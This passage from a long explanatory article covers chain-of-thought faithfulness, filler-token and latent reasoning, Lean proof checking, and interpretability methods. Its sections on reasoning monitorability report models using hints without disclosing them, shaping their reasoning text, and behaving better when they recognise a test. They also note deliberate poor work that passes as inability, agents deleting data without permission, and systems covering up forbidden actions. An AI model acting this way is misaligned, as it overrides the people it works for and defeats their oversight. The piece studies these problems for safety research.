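These theorems are about what a model could do with some choice of weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that they don't show training will find those weights. The limits also have little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. If one layer could do one round of combining, a 32-layer model could follow the ball through 2³² swaps, about 4.3 billion, without writing out any intermediate steps. When a real model loses the ball after thirty swaps, the more likely reason is that it never learned to combine swaps in pairs.

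Even so, the theory gives a reason why a network cannot always carry out the steps in its activations, which the Sudoku objection to Sun's argument lacked. To carry out an unlimited number of steps, an ordinary transformer has to feed its results back to the first layer, and it feeds back only tokens. The tokens therefore have a role in the computation, but this does not imply that they have to be English words or that the model uses them with the meanings a reader would give them.

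### Dots in place of words

Researchers can test whether the words in a model's reasoning matter by replacing them with something meaningless. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought the model had written for that question in 100 attempts. The dots did not improve the answers, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps only by giving the model extra computing time.

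*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and Merrill, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use a series of dots before answering to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that the same models could not solve when they answered immediately. But the models learned this only with specific, dense supervision, so an ordinary language model seemed unlikely to pick up the skill by itself.

Larger models have since picked it up. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which nobody had trained to use filler. The researchers put dots, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer. When DeepSeek V3 had to add a number to a single fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, its accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent. Three other tasks gave these results:

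| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Brauer and colleagues also cite work by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18 to 34 percent on questions with three linked facts. Qwen 3 480B, however, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than orderly ones. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect, because the model could not start working on a question it had not yet seen.

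In the task with two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact at the first few dots, the second fact at later ones, and the sum in late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still present but the sum was missing. The researchers also copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question to another that differed only in the fact to be recalled. The first question's answer then rose from around 96th to around 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The rate of complete swaps was modest, but the change in rank shows that the model uses what it computes at the dots.

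Unlike a written number in the game with the cups, a dot cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first, because the token is the same whatever the model has computed. Extra dots let the model do more computation in parallel but add no sequential steps, and a transformer with a long row of them stays within TC⁰.

Suppose that *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and the model must find 3*da* − 79. The intermediate results are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. With no filler, DeepSeek V3 forms these results at the single position where it answers, the early ones in early layers and the late ones in late layers. With 25 filler dots, the results appear in the same order of layers but are spread over the dots. When the model writes out its steps, each result appears just before the place where the model writes it. This calculation is short enough to fit within the layers, and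 the dots apparently give the model more room to finish it. On a problem too long for the layers, dots probably could not replace written steps.

### Wrong steps and irrelevant ones

Text that looks like reasoning but is wrong, or is about something else, is more of a problem for a reader than meaningless dots, which can't be mistaken for an account of how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into chains of thought to see whether the answers changed. On some tasks the models relied heavily on the text, and on others they mostly ignored it and gave the answer they would have given anyway.

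In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through mazes, with each solution preceded by a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took. They then trained other models on records taken from different mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models did about as well as the ones trained on correct records, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. This shows that even if training on reasoning steps improves a model's answers, the steps it writes aren't necessarily the ones that produced them. The experiment used small models and an artificial notation, so it doesn't show that language models treat English the same way.

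OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra, a much larger model, was told to think about anything except the question. The model filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, but still correctly identified an official from his nickname. The question tested recall, so the model could answer it in a single pass. OpenAI has not seen Astra do the same on problems that need written steps. According to the system card, the model does not seem able to use unrelated text to hide reasoning it depends on.

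Whether a model's written reasoning has to be meaningful depends on the task. For an easy question, the text can be about something unrelated, such as a desk. If the task is to track a ball through more moves than the model can follow without writing them down, the text has to contain the ball's positions in some form the model can use. Models learn to use ordinary English first because they learn from human writing, but the theorems would hold just as well for a code only the model understands.

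### Vectors in place of words

Tokens also limit how much information passes from one step to the next. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, while the activation it came from may have thousands of numbers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) removes this limit with a method called Coconut, which feeds the activation at the end of one pass directly into the next, without producing a token in between. Like writing out reasoning, and unlike writing filler dots, this makes the computation deeper.

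They trained GPT-2, a small model, this way. It got 34 percent of school mathematics problems right, compared with 43 percent when the same model wrote out a chain of thought and 17 percent when it answered immediately. On a puzzle about chains of logical relations that requires planning ahead, it scored 97 percent with vectors and 78 percent with a written chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues cite later work by Zhu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that trained latent tokens could store the intermediate results of a written chain of thought.

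Discrete tokens may have helped on the school problems because they round off small errors, but this is a guess. A model that writes "4" has rounded its result, so the next step starts from exactly 4. An unrounded vector carries its small errors into the next step, and these can build up over many steps. If this guess is right, symbols are better for long calculations and vectors for searches with many open possibilities, though one experiment on GPT-2 is too little to establish this.

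Newer models may be moving some of their reasoning out of the text. GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which an activation goes through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model outputs a token. This adds sequential steps that nobody can read in the text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, reports OpenAI's position that the technique is mostly or entirely unrelated to the difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning, but expresses doubts about this. The system card itself more specifically expresses confidence that architectural changes do not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

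### Searching inside a proof language

A model can also write in a language that another program can process. It could write a few lines of code for the cups and have a computer run them, so that the steps happen outside the network. The answer will be right only if the code is right. In mathematics, a program can also check the reasoning.

Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A Lean proof is a strict symbol system of the kind Harnad described. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, derives "P" from "P and Q" whatever P and Q are about, like the machine with the tape that Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that the kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it with independent software, so they don't have to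 trust the person or program that wrote it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in the Lean language. A neural network proposes a step, Lean applies it and returns what remains to be proved, and the system explores the most promising branches until nothing remains. Successful proofs then become training data for the network. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. According to a timeline on Lean's website, DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, in May 2026, with autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, translates problems from plain language into Lean itself, develops the proofs there and has a separate checker verify every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed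 journals* (2026).

In these systems, the formal language is part of the computation, because the checker's response to each step guides the next one. This keeps the search from building far on a false step. But the search can only use concepts that somebody has already defined in Lean, and much of current research relies on concepts that nobody has defined there.

Many models of 2026 instead reason in ordinary language and produce a paper that mathematicians can read. The formal proof follows later, if at all. OpenAI released 722 such papers on October 6, 2026. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026),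 a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

In this arrangement, the formal language serves as an interface. The model has found its proof by other means, and the Lean code lets others rely on it. A formal proof doesn't record how the model thought, but a supervisor doesn't need the chain of thought to know whether the theorem is true.

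### What a proof checker cannot check

The kernel establishes that a proof fits its statement. It can't establish that the statement says what someone meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

- for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since Lean's kernel would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would certify a one-line proof of a theorem named "Fermat's Last Theorem".

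An experienced user would notice either mistake in a two-line statement, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. Axiom's system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file containing the statement depends on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. Xena reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

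The author thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is evidence against errors that would turn a true statement into a false one, since a false statement has no proof, but it doesn't rule out errors that make the statement weaker than intended.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could wrongly conclude that the proof of the conjecture had been checked in Lean.

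The remaining guarantee depends on the checker being correct and on somebody running it. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the proof, its 13 million lines of code were too much for the author's own computer, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody is going to read that much code, but with a checker people have to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, which is far less even when those run to thousands of lines.

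### Reading a model's reasoning

Most of what AI agents do can't yet be checked the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. For example, nobody can yet write "did not sabotage the experiment" as a formal statement and have a program check the agent's work against it. Supervisors therefore read the chain of thought, or have another model read it. **Monitorability** is how well a reader can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning.

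The cups example suggests when this should work. If a model cannot follow forty swaps silently, it has to write down the ball's positions, and a reader has a good chance of finding them. If it can do the task in a single pass, the text may be complete, partial or made up afterwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was. Research that Brauer and colleagues summarise fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues put hints in prompts and found that reasoning models often used a hint, which takes little computation, without mentioning it. In some tests, the models disclosed the hint less than 20 percent of the time. By contrast, Emmons and colleagues argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to evade a monitor without considerable help.

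OpenAI measures monitorability by having a model perform a task while a second model answers a question about what the first one did. The question may be whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps the model took, or whether it tried to cheat a reward system. The score depends on two rates, and in the simplest form it is their product:

score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

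A monitor that detects 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of innocent ones would score 0.72. A monitor that always raises the alarm would score 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arises because monitors generally do better with longer chains of thought, and Astra's are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length from the two models, the gap largely closed in several tests.

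The gap did not close in two tests, one on destructive actions and the other on a patient's opinion in health questions. In these tests, a change that OpenAI had introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained a rationale that looked independent of the change. More text would not help a supervisor detect that kind of influence. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

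Astra also depends less on written reasoning than earlier models do. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do far more than they could, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not write the steps in its answer either. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer the model to customers with reasoning switched off.

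OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning text by giving them instructions such as to use only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent. OpenAI treats high compliance as a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could in principle shape it for other reasons. During training, models became better both at controlling their reasoning text and at doing without it, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, which would limit the problem mainly to tasks that need little reasoning.

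Anthropic's models have moved in the same direction. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these reports don't show which model is harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who regards the ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

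A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI takes this and other tests as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it may well be. But if a monitor with the full record also detects less of what Astra does, some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and the counts alone cannot show how much. That explanation is less likely here because the misbehaviour consisted largely of visible actions, such as deleting data without permission.

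The decline matters most for behaviour that looks innocent from outside. A supervisor can see from an agent's actions that it deleted a database. But an agent that deliberately does poor work on a safety experiment may act just like one that lacks the skill, and a supervisor could have used the written reasoning to distinguish them.

Reasoning that a model leaves out of its text may still be readable in its activations. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every dot and every layer, subtracted the average over many examples to remove formatting noise, and gave the fifty highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. This method recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of examples, without labels or training. The tasks had clear intermediate values, such as 77 and 35 on the way to 112, but an intention to do poor work may not correspond to any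 single token. Lindsey nevertheless cites the growth of unwritten reasoning as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to put more effort into inspecting activations directly.

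## Finding named concepts in activations

An intention to do poor work has no token of its own, so a lens that lists tokens may never show it. A researcher who suspects the intention can instead collect examples that involve it and examples that don't, then look for differences in the activations. Probes and concept vectors work this way. Sparse autoencoders don't require a concept in advance, but they produce thousands of features that somebody has to name afterwards.

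### Probes and concept vectors

To build a probe for "red wing", a researcher runs a vision model on many photographs, records the activation *h* at one layer for each, and notes which photographs show a red wing. A logistic probe turns an activation into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for red wings and close to 0 for everything else, but leaves the vision model unchanged. The probability *p* is 0.5 when *w*·*h* + *b* is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2.

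The simplest way to get a concept vector needs no training at all. The researcher averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

*v* = mean of *h* with the concept − mean of *h* without it

Suppose activations had only three numbers and the collection held four photographs:

- With a red wing: (4, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 5), with mean (3, 2, 4)
- Without a red wing: (1, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 1), with mean (1, 1, 2)
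- Difference: *v* = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3

To classify a new photograph, the researcher projects its activation *h* onto *v* by computing *h*·*v* and dividing by the length of *v*. For (4, 1, 3) this gives (8 + 1 + 6)/3 = 5. The two means project to about 5.3 and 2.3. Since 5 is above their halfway point of 3.8, the photograph is classified as showing a red wing.

For language models, researchers usually create the two groups by changing the prompt. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked a model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Truth is objective". Half the prompts began with a prefix that evoked a concept, for example an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They did this for 512 concepts and tested each vector by **steering**,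 which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a concept vector to its activations or removing one.

The result depended heavily on which token the activation came from. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a vector taken at the marker that opens the header of the model's reply worked for 74.5 percent of fears, while one taken at the marker that closes the header worked for only 10.3 percent. For moods, the closing marker did better, at 99 percent compared with 72.5 percent for the opening marker. The closing marker averaged 49.3 percent across all five classes of concept. Choosing the token at each layer that drew most heavily on the prefix raised the average to 78.2 percent, and two further changes to the method raised it to about 95 percent. A concept vector may therefore fail because of the method used, so its failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

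### Decodable and used

A probe can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with how the model works. Been Kim and colleagues addressed this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), which introduced concept activation vectors. They wanted to know, for example, whether an image classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
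2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the stripes.
3. For each photograph *x* of a zebra, calculate the sensitivity *S*(*x*) = ∇*g*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*, where *g* is the zebra score as a function of the activation.
4. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

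The sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra score would rise if the activation moved slightly towards "striped". A fraction of 0.8 means such a move would raise the score for 80% of the zebra photographs. Any two sets of photographs will produce some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from those of the random sets' vectors.

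A concept can be decodable but unused. In the red-wing example, suppose the rest of the network computes its output as *g* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, so that the gradient is (1, −2, 0). The sensitivity to *v* is then (2 − 2 + 0)/3 = 0. Since *g* equals −1 at both group means, the average output is the same with and without red wings, even though a probe would find them easily.

A gradient describes only the effects of tiny changes, so a larger intervention is a better test. Adding the concept's vector isn't sufficient, because a large addition can create an activation that the model would never produce by itself, and the response is then weak evidence about ordinary processing. It is more informative to remove the concept from the model's activations on ordinary inputs and see whether the behaviour it is supposed to explain disappears. Researchers may also be able to predict from the weights whether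 changing a feature will steer behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict this.

Even when the model uses a direction, that direction may track the reeds around the birds instead of their wings. Suppose the third number in the example tracks reeds. A photograph of reeds with no bird in it, (1, 1, 5), projects to 4.3 and is wrongly classified as showing a red wing. A photograph of a red wing against a bare sky, (3, 2, 1), projects to only 3.3 and is missed. Test photographs from the same marsh would not expose the mistake, because reeds and red wings appear together there too. The researcher needs **held-out contexts**, meaning test examples in which the features that usually accompany the concept are absent or reversed.

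A probe can also learn the task by itself. For example, a large, flexible probe may memorise which words are nouns even if the activations encode only which word is present. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a **control task** in 2019 to test for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 1 and "run" always a 0, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels, which it can learn only by memorising. If a probe scores 97 percent on nouns and 95 percent on the random labels, its success on nouns is very weak evidence that the activations encode whether a word is a noun. Scores of 95 and 60 percent would be much better evidence.

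Another control is to run the whole method on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of spots at once. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with explicit alternatives. A random network is a demanding comparison for a probe because random weights can preserve a lot of information about the input. If the probe works just as well on the random network,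 its accuracy is no evidence that training produced the concept.

### Features first, names afterwards

These methods can find only the concepts a researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to avoid this limit. They are motivated by **superposition**, the idea that a network could store more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once and the interference between them stays small. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and each of these could represent a concept. If so, individual coordinates would mix many concepts together, and a researcher would first have to recover the directions.

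A **sparse autoencoder**, the kind of network that *Beyond Interpretability* applied to bird photographs, learns from millions of activations. For each activation *h*, it computes:

- features: *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)
- reconstruction: *ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂
- loss: ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. There are usually many more features than numbers in *h*, and each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction. The first part of the loss penalises differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The columns have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns. Many newer versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of features to be active.

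This loss has no term for human concepts. Training produces numbered features, such as feature 1,207, each with a direction and a list of passages on which it was active. A person or another language model then has to suggest a name for each one. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* follows this usual order. The company first trained an autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3-8B, using a large collection of chat conversations, then labeled the features with an automated pipeline.

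The sparsity penalty can cause a feature to miss some examples of its concept. Suppose the model represents "bird" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the bird is a robin, so a robin's activation is (1, 1). An autoencoder with a "bird" feature and a "robin" feature needs both at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the direction (1, 1) gives the same perfect reconstruction at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "bird" feature that is active for gulls and herons but inactive for robins. A supervisor who saw that the feature was inactive could wrongly conclude that there was no bird. Testing the feature on labeled examples of each kind of bird, instead of looking only at the passages where it was active, would reveal the problem.

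Features can also split when an autoencoder is made larger. An autoencoder with a few thousand features may have one for birds, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate features for gulls, herons and robins and none for birds in general. Both can reconstruct the activations well, so the number of features depends partly on the researcher's choices and is not a count of the model's concepts. Training autoencoders of several sizes shows which features appear in all of them.

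A feature can have a clear meaning and still get the wrong label. Labellers usually look at the passages that activate the feature most strongly. If these are all about gulls, the labels "birds", "seaside" and "white things" fit equally well. Labellers can distinguish between them by using each label to predict the feature's activity on new passages, including near misses such as a white yacht and a brown gull. Passages also show only what activates a feature, which may not reveal how the feature affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a single unit in Llama 3.1 that helps produce "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a password-cracking program and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The unit's automated description omits the name because it covers only when the unit is active.

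### How the methods compare in practice

For some time, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by their loss, meaning how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting text, and Lucius Bushnaq argued that this damage was greater than it looked. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he estimated that one of the best autoencoders of the time typically did as much damage as cutting the model's training compute to less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth. Papers had made the increase in the model's loss look small by reporting it on a linear scale, although going from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed in reply but noted that the conversion to compute is hard to make accurately.

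A poor reconstruction can still be useful, so Nanda's team tried autoencoders on practical tasks. They expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, since it should depend less on accidental correlations like the one with the reeds. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, a post from March 2025, tested this by looking for harmful intent in users' prompts. The ordinary linear probes did better, including on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. Nanda, Engels and colleagues later reviewed this work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and reported similarly poor results for removing knowledge from models. They think they learned far more from such tasks than from six months of improving the loss. They still find autoencoders useful for discovering things they had not expected.

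AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, gave similar results. Simple methods such as the difference of means were best at detecting concepts, prompting was best at steering, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

The probe unsurprisingly detected the concept better than the autoencoder, because a probe learns from labeled examples of the concept it has to detect. The comparison shows that a supervisor with good examples gains little from an autoencoder. A supervisor without examples cannot train a probe, and researchers still use autoencoders to explore what a model represents. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson, working with Anthropic, were still developing a version of the autoencoder that averages activations over whole turns of a conversation.

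The newest comparison, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), uses no trained tool. It tests the **neurons** of open models, the individual units inside the feed-forward networks. Each neuron computes one number and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it already provides a detector and a steering vector. An AI agent or a similarity search picked neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without labeled examples.

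| Task | Neurons compared with other methods |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than searching for keywords or similar text, usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples |
| Steering behaviour | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing fine-tuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. A test of only the models' answers could have missed this.

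### Two teams give up on full decomposition

Many researchers had hoped to go well beyond detecting single concepts, by breaking a network down completely into understandable parts and describing how the parts produce its behaviour. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped pursuing this goal. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's real successes had come from incomplete but useful understanding. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks.

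Their main example is an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for the concept of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They needed one good concept vector for this, not a general theory of the model. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, suggested that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be enough to help, provided that other safeguards covered the rest.

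One reader objected that important discoveries rarely come from asking in advance what will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work that way. The post's argument is about where a team with particular skills can do the most good in limited time, and it does not claim that ambitious work is pointless or should stop.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include the growth of unwritten reasoning and incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted,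 and they can't wait for a complete account of the model. The team still does basic research, including studying models at other levels of description.

### Are the neurons already legible?

Between these two announcements, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misjudged how tangled networks are. Cammarata had helped establish the pessimistic view while at OpenAI. The best-known evidence for it was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions **polysemantic**, and superposition became the leading explanation for them. If that explanation is right, studying neurons directly is hopeless, and researchers must first untangle the network with something like a sparse autoencoder.

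Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, presents a different explanation as a working hypothesis:

1. The classic examples were misread. The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that both have in common. In another famous case, a car feature seemed to be stored across a set of dog neurons, but no later part of the network reads that combination.
2. InceptionV1's last layer looked incoherent because of flaws in its architecture and weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.
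3. Smaller versions of the improved network did not pack unrelated things together. Their neurons covered coarser categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This held over a 300-fold range of sizes.
4. Most apparent mixtures in language models come from growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all.
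5. So researchers can study neurons directly.

The most often repeated figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which found that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" had one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative values of a neuron. About 7 percent of poles had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent were not understood. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". This is a serious qualification, because counting "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job, for example, reduces the number of neurons found to have two.

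*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire co-written by Cammarata, reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. In another test, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

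This last test is fairly easy. A random passage is unlikely to mention birds, so the description "birds" would score well even for a neuron that responds only to gulls. Two harder tests support the descriptions better. Simulating strong activations token by token from the description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

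Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result with a different method, using the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Individual neurons can be legible even if a model uses superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Space in the stream is scarce because every layer has to communicate through it, but superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, researchers might be able to read neurons one at a time but still need probes or autoencoders for the stream.

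The most specific criticism so far concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. Between the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has far more neurons. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. For the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, including a part of the network that is active for every token raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8 to about 18 percent.

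These numbers are consistent with the claim that single neurons are legible, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately, but there would be many neurons to read. In the Qwen audit, roughly 3 percent of neurons were not understood. If the same share of the 286,000 neurons were not understood, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token.

Other replies were harsher. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026)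 reports that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

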